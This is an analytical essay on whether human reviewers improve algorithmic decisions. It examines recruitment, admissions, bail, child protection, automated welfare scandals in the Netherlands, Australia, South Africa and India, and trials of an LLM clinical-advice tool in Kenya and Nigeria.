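Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has first recommended 100 candidates, whom the recruiters are free to ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers, covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 vacancies and skipped them for the other 21,695.

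Kaya and Bogers measure fairness by conditional demographic parity, which holds when two groups have the same chance of selection within a defined pool of candidates. They divide the rate for women by the rate for men:

ratio = P(selected | woman, in the pool) / P(selected | man, in the pool)

If recruiters contact 400 of the 10,000 women in a pool and 500 of the 10,000 men, the contact rates are 4% and 5%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity.

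| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, had recruiters contacted them all | 0.699 |
| Contacts by recruiters who skipped the AI | 0.813 |
| All contacts by recruiters who checked the AI first | 0.854 |
| – of these, contacts from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, contacts from recruiters' own later searches | 0.876 |

The AI alone fell below the four-fifths threshold, while both groups of recruiters were above it. Recruiters who looked at the AI's list chose a more balanced set of people from it than the AI's ranking would have produced, then a still more balanced set in their own searches. Careful attention seems to have helped, since among recruiters who skipped the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs shown on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted.

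Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI together are fairer than either alone. They have fairly strong evidence that human selection improved on the AI's list, but weaker evidence that checking the AI improved on recruiters working alone. They report the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063, but it is 0.041. Because 0.063 is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, it is unclear which comparison their significance test refers to.

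Recruiters also chose when to use the AI, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed. The vacancies they checked may therefore have been ones where a balanced list was easier to produce. The AI's ratios suggest this. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 on the vacancies that recruiters checked and 0.699 on all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 on those they skipped. Recruiters did not influence these lists, yet the ratios differ by about 0.03, most of the 0.041 that the paper credits to combining people and AI. An experiment that randomly hid the recommendations for some vacancies would show whether the choice of vacancies explains the result.

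The second limit is that recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos, dates of birth or gender, which Jobindex masks in search results. A recruiter who preferred men would have had to guess candidates' gender from their careers, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who can see these details. The AI may be more skewed than the recruiters partly because it was trained on data from a period when they could still see names and photos. If so, masking may explain some of the benefit that the paper attributes to human oversight.

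The main figures are also "conditional" only on having a CV online that month, not on being qualified for the vacancy. If Jobindex handled many more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, the ratio of women's chance of contact to men's would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated every qualified person alike. The paper partly addresses this by calculating separate ratios for 87 job categories. Women had a lower chance of contact in about 85% of them, including childcare, where most CVs are women's and the ratio was 0.73. The mix of vacancies therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

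### Admissions officers who saw different scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a highly selective American university. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, using the same method but past decisions from different years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. This design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants a worse score than they deserved.

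Where the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers found no clear effect for under-represented minorities or for applicants whose parents had not been to university. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, who followed biased advice closely, had far less information about each candidate.

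The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but a smaller effect could still matter because only about 4% of these applicants got in. A one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, and the estimated 0.42 points, if real, would raise them by about a tenth.

It is also unclear why the officers were so little affected. They may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated small differences as unimportant. Both models learned from the university's past decisions, so they could share a bias against the same group, and the experiment would not reveal whether officers corrected it. Every applicant had a score, so there is no comparison with officers working unaided.

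### Judges who set bail

A Kentucky reform gave judges a recommended default for bail, based on a risk score. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's 2019 study, judges replaced the default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Judges' discretion was meant to protect defendants from a crude score, but it widened the racial gap in detention.

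*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes two sources of this gap in Albright's findings. Individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often. The second pattern can create a disparity even if every judge is impartial, so an audit of each judge would not detect it. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants and its judges follow 80% of recommendations to release, while another has 50 of each and its judges follow 50%. Across both counties, 69% of the white defendants are released as recommended, but only 55% of the Black defendants are.

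Overrides can also favour a disadvantaged group. Lee and colleagues, citing Stevenson and Doleac, report that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The effects of overrides depend on what the staff value or fear. Allegheny's call workers investigated fewer Black families than they would have by following the tool, while Kentucky's judges used overrides to impose harsher terms on Black defendants.

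### Outcomes that nobody observes

Courts learn whether a released defendant came back for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have, so they never learn whether overriding the tool to jail someone was necessary. Researchers can compare defendants with similar files, but a judge may have heard something at the hearing that is not in the file. Researchers cannot tell from the records whether such facts are more common for one group, which would explain part of the apparent bias, or whether judges merely believe they are, in which case the bias is real.

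The Allegheny data have a similar problem. Researchers there judged accuracy partly by whether a child later entered foster care, but an investigation makes foster care more likely. If a worker closes a case without anyone visiting the family and the child is not removed, the decision looks correct even if the child was in danger. The comparison also reversed when the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%, but the corrected figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate, and they add that workers were not trying to predict foster care.

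Grimon and Mills reduced the problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated. They still had to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions, and they used the children for whom teams saw no score. Where the tool would have agreed with the team, they used the actual outcome. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the tool. Where only the tool would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much a visit might have helped. Even with the assumption that favoured it, the tool alone did no better than teams with the tool for any plausible benefit from a visit. The teams' results looked slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

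Selection also begins before any worker or tool sees a case. In the Colorado county, teachers, doctors and police officers make most of the reports, and Black and Hispanic children are overrepresented in them relative to their share of the population. A team that treated every reported child equally would pass that imbalance on. The Jobindex data don't include final hires, because the company does not know whom employers chose, and a balanced list of contacts could still lead to an unbalanced set of hires.

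Agencies can sometimes collect the missing outcomes on purpose, as DWP does with its control sample of low-risk requests. A child protection agency could hardly justify sending investigators to families at random, so it needs outside records, such as hospital data, to learn what happened to the children it decided not to visit.

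## Court cases and official inquiries into automated welfare

Courts and official inquiries can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see, such as internal emails, legal advice and sworn testimony. This makes them a good source on why a reviewer failed to stop a harm. However, governments generally set up inquiries only after something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often automated welfare systems fail, or whether systems with reviewers fail less often than systems without them.

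The best-known scandals also involve less AI than people often assume. Two of the four systems in the table applied simple rules and did not learn from data.

| System | How it worked | Where people stood |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits (risk model used 2013–2020) | Machine learning gave applications a risk score | Caseworkers examined the highest-scoring applications |
| Robodebt, Australia (2015–2019) | A fixed formula averaged people's annual income | Most staff checks disappeared, and recipients had to disprove debts |
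| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa (since 2020) | Fixed rules searched databases and added up bank deposits | Nobody reviewed the first decision; a tribunal heard appeals |
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana, India (since 2016) | Software linked records that seemed to describe the same person, and fixed rules then excluded households | Officials could check a household's circumstances but often trusted the software |

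### Suspicion without reasons in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later account for what they spent. From 2013 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score. Caseworkers examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these caseworkers received no information about why a score was high.

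One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuses of nationality data. Caseworkers could not correct for the bias because they could not see how nationality had affected a score. They were given files that were supposed to be suspicious and had to work out why for themselves, whereas the referrals DWP's staff receive include some low-risk requests.

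Being selected for a check was dangerous because the tax authority applied the law harshly. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Under such a rule, biased selection leads to unequal outcomes even if every caseworker is accurate and impartial. Suppose 10% of applications contain a small mistake, regardless of nationality, and caseworkers check 2% of applications from Dutch nationals and 5% from foreign nationals. Then 0.2% of the Dutch applicants lose their benefit, compared with 0.5% of the foreign ones.

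The model accounts for only part of the scandal. In some of the best-documented cases, an anti-fraud team put families under suspicion by treating every client of a suspect childminding agency as a possible fraudster. Officials also searched by nationality themselves. According to the data protection authority, they requested data on all of the roughly 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a report of possible fraud by fewer than 200 Ghanaian applicants. Replacing the model with these officials' judgement would not have removed the discrimination.

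Parents who objected could wait years for an answer, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. Going to court seldom helped, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act on it.

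A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as officials and ministers. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, including those who were singled out by people rather than by the model. The scandal influenced later projects, including Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer welfare model.

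### Robodebt and the reversed burden of proof

In Australia, the government removed most human checks from the recovery of welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the scheme to a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records and treated a mismatch as a possible debt.

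Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for the year, so the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights. This is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount all year. If a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, the year's income is A$26,000. The formula averages this to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The formula was the same for everybody, but its errors fell on people with irregular work, such as casual workers and students.

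Until Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for details before they raised a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the mismatch, and if they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the software could use the average. Staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the payslips and bank statements itself. Recipients could not compel a former employer to provide records. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Commission criticised the scheme for expecting people to establish what they had earned up to five years earlier, when nobody had warned them they might have to.

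The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023).

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals also rejected debts based on averages. But it did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not challenge them, though a challenge could have led to a more authoritative ruling. The department accepted these individual losses and kept using averages for everyone else.

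*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that Australia's Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019. By then recipients were challenging their debts in the Federal Court. One of them, Madeleine Masterton, later told the Royal Commission that she still did not know how or why the department had raised her debt. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

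### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23), and people could apply only online. The eligibility checks that a court examined in a legal challenge to the grant were simple, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the challenge as a warning about AI. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looked for applicants in government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance, student aid and tax. From 2022 it also asked banks whether more than a set amount, now R624, had entered an applicant's account that month.

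The databases were out of date. The applicants cited in court a 2021 estimate that SASSA wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible claimants. In an interview with the investigative group Open Secrets, the SASSA manager Brenton van Vrede acknowledged that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded" (May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*). The bank check was meant to remedy this, and its result prevailed when it conflicted with a database.

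Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost the grant in January 2023 because the bank check had found additional income. She told the court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. When applicants complained about the bank check in its early days, SASSA's technical staff asked their counterparts at the bank whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede said that there was little chance of error because the program only adds up the money coming in. But a bank can add up deposits correctly without knowing what they were for, and Sibya's objection was that the R1,000 was not income.

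For *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 poor people who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. They judged that an average of 76% each month were eligible. "Alternative income" accounted for 71% of the rejections, but only 24% of respondents had means above the limit. The researchers asked otherwise eligible people who had failed the bank check about money they had received. Of the 230 transfers they classified, 51 were for someone else, such as a parent who had lost a bank card, and 109 were occasional help from relatives or friends, some of it probably from people in the same household.

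The survey cannot show the system's overall error rate because it excluded everyone who received the grant in all three months. It also relied on what people said they earned, and the researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case. Even so, the explanations are useful because they reveal an error that more accurate arithmetic could not fix.

### Appeals that could not consider new evidence

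Rejected applicants could appeal to a tribunal whose members, according to The Citizen, were independent professionals from outside the agency and the department responsible. In principle, this was a stronger safeguard than review by the official who made the first decision. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting evidence they had not given in the original application, and the application form had no space to explain a deposit. The tribunal therefore lacked the relevant information, and its review was nominal, mostly repeating the automated check.

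Howson and colleagues found in SASSA's figures that, from June to October 2022, every appeal against a rejection on grounds of income failed. In the financial year 2023/24, applicants lodged 10 million appeals on all grounds and lost 98% of them. The official in charge of appeals said this was because better checks had caught people who did not qualify. Counsel for the Institute for Economic Justice called a later refusal rate of 99% a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

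The refusal rate cannot show which side is right. If an appeal runs the same check on the same deposits, it will produce the same result whether or not the first decision was correct. A useful test would be to let a sample of appellants explain their deposits to an official and count how many decisions change.

The appeal was particularly unhelpful to people who lacked one of the things that the system took for granted:

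- **Documents.** Failed identity checks made up about 11% of rejections in the survey, although only 2.5% of eligible respondents lacked an identity document. People with the old green identity book made up 36% of those declined and 27% of those approved. Appeals on identity grounds seemed to succeed more often than appeals about income, but the survey found only 32 people who had ever won an appeal of any kind.
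- **Phones and data.** Applicants had to appeal online within 90 days. Of those who appealed, 40% always had internet access, compared with 27% of those who did not. Some 26% of those who appealed had been to university or college, compared with 14% of the others.
- **Bank records.** A rule change in 2024 in effect required every applicant to have a bank account. People who shared an account could fail because of a relative's money, and they could not send the tribunal a letter or a statement to explain whose it was.

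These differences are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for other characteristics, but they fit Green's objection that many people lack the means to appeal. SASSA was already declining eligible women more often than eligible men before anyone appealed. Howson and colleagues suspect that the bank check counted child support as the mother's income.

### The High Court's ruling and the appeal

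In January 2025, High Court judge Twala ruled for the applicants on nearly every point in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge found it unreasonable to accept grant applications only online, since many of the people the grant was for had no smartphone or internet access. The judge also declared the regulations authorising the database and bank checks unconstitutional, and called the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable. The ruling defined "income" as regular money from work, business or investments, which would exclude a contribution to a funeral. The judge also deleted the word "not" from the rule that grant applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

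The judge found errors and also concluded that the government was using the barriers to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. When new regulations took effect in April 2022, monthly approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall does not measure the harm done by automation. A further legal challenge later raised the limit to R624.

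The case relied on sworn statements from people who had lost the grant, and the government did not contest what they said about database errors. The statements were enough to show that the system excluded eligible people, but the court did not have to measure how many.

The government's appeal suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, but had not ruled by 25 November (Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were receiving the grant then. The delay is holding up a permanent income support policy, which officials may have to revise if the government loses.

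At the hearing, the government's counsel argued that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). Applicants who disagreed with a rejection could correct the government's records and appeal. This would help someone a database still listed as employed, but Sibya had no record to correct, because the R1,000 really had entered the account. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at a SASSA office. The applicants' counsel replied that the High Court's order would only add that option for new applicants and leave the online system in place.

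The argument that human review would cause paralysis is strong against reviewing everybody, but weaker against reviewing appeals. At five minutes each, about a million appeals a month would take roughly 83,000 hours, or about 520 full-time reviewers. At half an hour each, they would take more than 3,000 reviewers. Reviewing all 15 million people every month would take about 7,800 reviewers even at five minutes each. The government could also reduce the number of appeals by changing the rule that counts every deposit as income.

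The Global Center on AI Governance, which the court admitted as an outside adviser, argued that people subject to automated decisions about their means of survival must receive individual reasons they can understand. These reasons would be a clear improvement on a bare rejection, and software could supply them cheaply. But an applicant who learns that a burial contribution was counted as income also needs someone with the authority to exclude it.

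### Mistaken identities in Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who could keep a card for subsidised food. The system linked records from different government databases when they appeared to belong to the same person or household. The state then applied its eligibility rules to the combined record. For example, a family that owned a car did not qualify for a card.

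*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera by the journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the researcher Divij Joshi, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The state's system had recorded that her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, owned a car that in fact belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali. The rule about cars was simple, so the error came from the matching of records, known as entity resolution. Such software may use machine learning to determine whether two slightly different names or addresses belong together, but outsiders could not inspect the state's system to see how it did so.

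Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications. Some of these decisions came before the Samagra Vedika system, and some of the households were ineligible, so the totals do not show how many mistakes the system made. The state cancelled the cards without visiting the households, and many learned of the decision only when a shop refused to serve them. They then had to prove that they did not own a car, which is harder to prove than ownership.

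Officials could check a family's circumstances and restore a card, but the investigation found that they often sided with the software even when a family had evidence that it was wrong. This looks like automation bias, but an official who restored a card would also have had to take responsibility for contradicting the state's records.

More reversals came after the activist S. Q. Masood took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which ordered the state in April 2022 to verify the cancelled cards in the field. Nearly 492,000 households asked for a new check. Officials found 15,471 households (7.5%) eligible in the first 206,000 or so cases they completed. The court's order led officials to find thousands of errors, but the figure covers only people who heard about the check and asked for it. It also depends on the judgment of the officials, some of whom may have gone on trusting the software.

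### Why noticing the mistake was not enough

Giving caseworkers more time per file would have helped Bismillah Bee, because an official who visited the home could have seen that there was no car. It would have done less for many people affected by the other systems. Even a conscientious Dutch caseworker who found a small gap in a parent's receipts had to apply a rule that took away the whole benefit. A South African tribunal member with an hour for each appeal would still have seen only the total of the deposits. These reviewers needed the authority to depart from a rule, or a way to get it changed.

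Savings targets made officials less likely to reverse automated decisions. Robodebt began as a budget measure, so each debt a reviewer cancelled reduced the promised savings. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to justify its cost, which rewarded staff for recovering money whether or not their suspicions were correct. Wrongly refusing a claim costs such a programme money only if the claimant appeals and wins.

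Few people can afford to challenge a decision individually. A successful appeal in South Africa was worth R370 for one month, and SASSA reassessed every recipient the next month. The average amount Australia wrongly recovered, about A$2,000, would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. It can therefore be rational for each claimant to give up, even when their combined losses reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Cases that challenge a rule on behalf of everyone affected avoid this problem, and they did more to stop these systems than individual appeals did.

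Affected people and their organisations brought the cases in Australia, South Africa and India. They had noticed problems that the agencies had missed or ignored, for example that a bank deposit may belong to somebody else. This supports the argument for consulting them when an agency designs a system, though it does not prove that an agency set on saving money would have listened. Suing was also slow. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and in late November 2026, almost four years after Sibya lost the grant, the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment was still pending.

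## Clinical trials where doctors and specialists are scarce

Many officials in the welfare cases lacked the authority to correct a mistake. Clinicians usually have that authority, but in many places they have no specialist to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not doctors, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Software that gave them sound advice could narrow the gap between people who can see a doctor and people who can't. But the officers would have to judge advice about conditions they may know little about.

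### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which has run in the background since January 2025. When a clinical officer finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis or the medications and moves on, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions and a summary of treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

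- Green means no concern, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical concern, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The officer can accept, change or disregard the advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, the model also raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

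With AI Consult, officers form their own view before they see any advice, which is one of the remedies that experiments on automation bias suggest. However, the model receives only what the officer types, so the officer still has to examine the patient. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, which Njeri had overlooked, and advised checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

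### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics after Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinicians. In records rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half, so clinicians with the tool still made many errors.

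Clinicians with AI Consult also seemed to learn from it, as the share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The tool reduced errors more once Penda began encouraging staff to use it. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI ran most of this study, which made a more independent trial valuable.

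### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without AI Consult, because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients treated without it. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group the officer was in, judged whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. Failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

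Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures.

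The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. Suppose AI cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.5% at another. If 800 of 1,000 patients in the AI group but only 200 of 1,000 in the other group attend the first clinic, and the rest attend the second, there will be 25 failures with AI and 16 without, even though AI helped at both clinics.

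The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

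As in the earlier study, the tool improved the records. The panel reviewed 2,000 records, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But there was no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, prescribed malaria drugs, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the 4 cents doesn't include building and maintaining the system.

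### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, as in the first study, and one such error in 20 would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent about 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range but too few for the trial to detect. Some benefits would also appear much later than 14 days. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart disease over many years.

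A good treatment plan also won't help a patient who can't afford the medicine or stops taking it. Notes can improve more than the care they describe. Penda's software helps officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a note may list a sensible alternative diagnosis that the officer barely considered.

A physician who reads the record later also cannot see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much this matters at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after advice from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and afterwards assessed the health worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

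The on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. Advice from the model lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Academic physicians who worked only from the records of 59 of these patients judged that the advice cut the share of plans with errors by 16 points, from 63% to about 48%. For the same patients, the on-site physicians saw a fall of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance.

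Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the on-site physicians may have learned in conversation that the patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment. The researchers chose these 59 cases because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical.

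After advice from the model, health workers planned more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but independent laboratory testing showed that nearly all the extra tests would have been negative. They also planned fewer unnecessary malaria tests. The advice did not significantly improve the detection of any of the three conditions or the choice of treatment for them. These results are a reason not to treat Penda's better records as proof of better care, though they come from another country, less-trained staff and a different model, OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's AEA RCT Registry entry.

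### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had their panel review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts during the Kenyan trial. The panel considered about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice clinically unjustified.

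That last figure reflects the panel's judgment of whether an officer was justified in following the advice to the extent that they did. It does not mean that officers mistreated most of these patients. The table, compiled from the trial's counts, shows where the unjustified decisions came from.

| What the officer did | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | Decisions judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
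| Followed it fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 of 195 |
| Followed it partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 of 573 |
| Did not follow it | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 of 232 |

In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer partly followed the advice. These could include an officer who acted on three of the model's four suggestions, or one who acted on only the least important. The panel's verdicts also seem to depend heavily on its opinion of the advice. Officers fully followed 180 pieces of safe advice, and the panel approved 180 decisions to follow advice fully. If these are the same cases, "justified" mostly means that the officer did what good advice recommended. The 71.6% is therefore better evidence that officers left useful advice unused than that they harmed patients.

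In the table, the officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice but only 22% of the safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. However, they fully followed about a fifth of each. These percentages are imprecise because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe, but they don't suggest that an officer's approval reliably filters out unsafe advice.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

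Clinicians using AI Consult's first version adopted bad advice about as often as officers in the trial but seem to have left more good advice unused. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 (58%), close to the 60% for unsafe advice in the trial. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by this advice. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a risky plan safer, whereas officers in the trial followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly.

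Clinicians using the first version may have followed bad advice more often than good advice (58% versus 22%) because they had a habit of sticking to their first plan, rather than because they trusted the bad advice more. They changed nothing in 62% of the consultations. An audit of the most serious harmful advice found that much of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Clinicians follow advice of that kind by doing nothing, whereas acting on good advice means changing the plan. If they do have this habit, making people decide before they see the AI's advice may protect them from the model's mistakes but make them slower to correct their own.

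Interviews and usage records from the same clinics suggest other reasons why good advice went unused. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians often skipped the first version when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they were confident about. Its advice sometimes conflicted with Kenyan guidelines or recommended drugs unavailable in the country, and it once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Slow internet connections also delayed responses. The second version's automatic checks address overconfidence, but clinicians who have seen the model recommend an unavailable drug still have a reason to doubt its next suggestion.

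The Nigerian health workers were even less selective. The model made almost four recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed roughly 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away. Yet in 95% of cases they said the advice helped them provide better care, and they reported a model error in only 0.5%. They had to fill in an explanation to report an error, which may have discouraged them.

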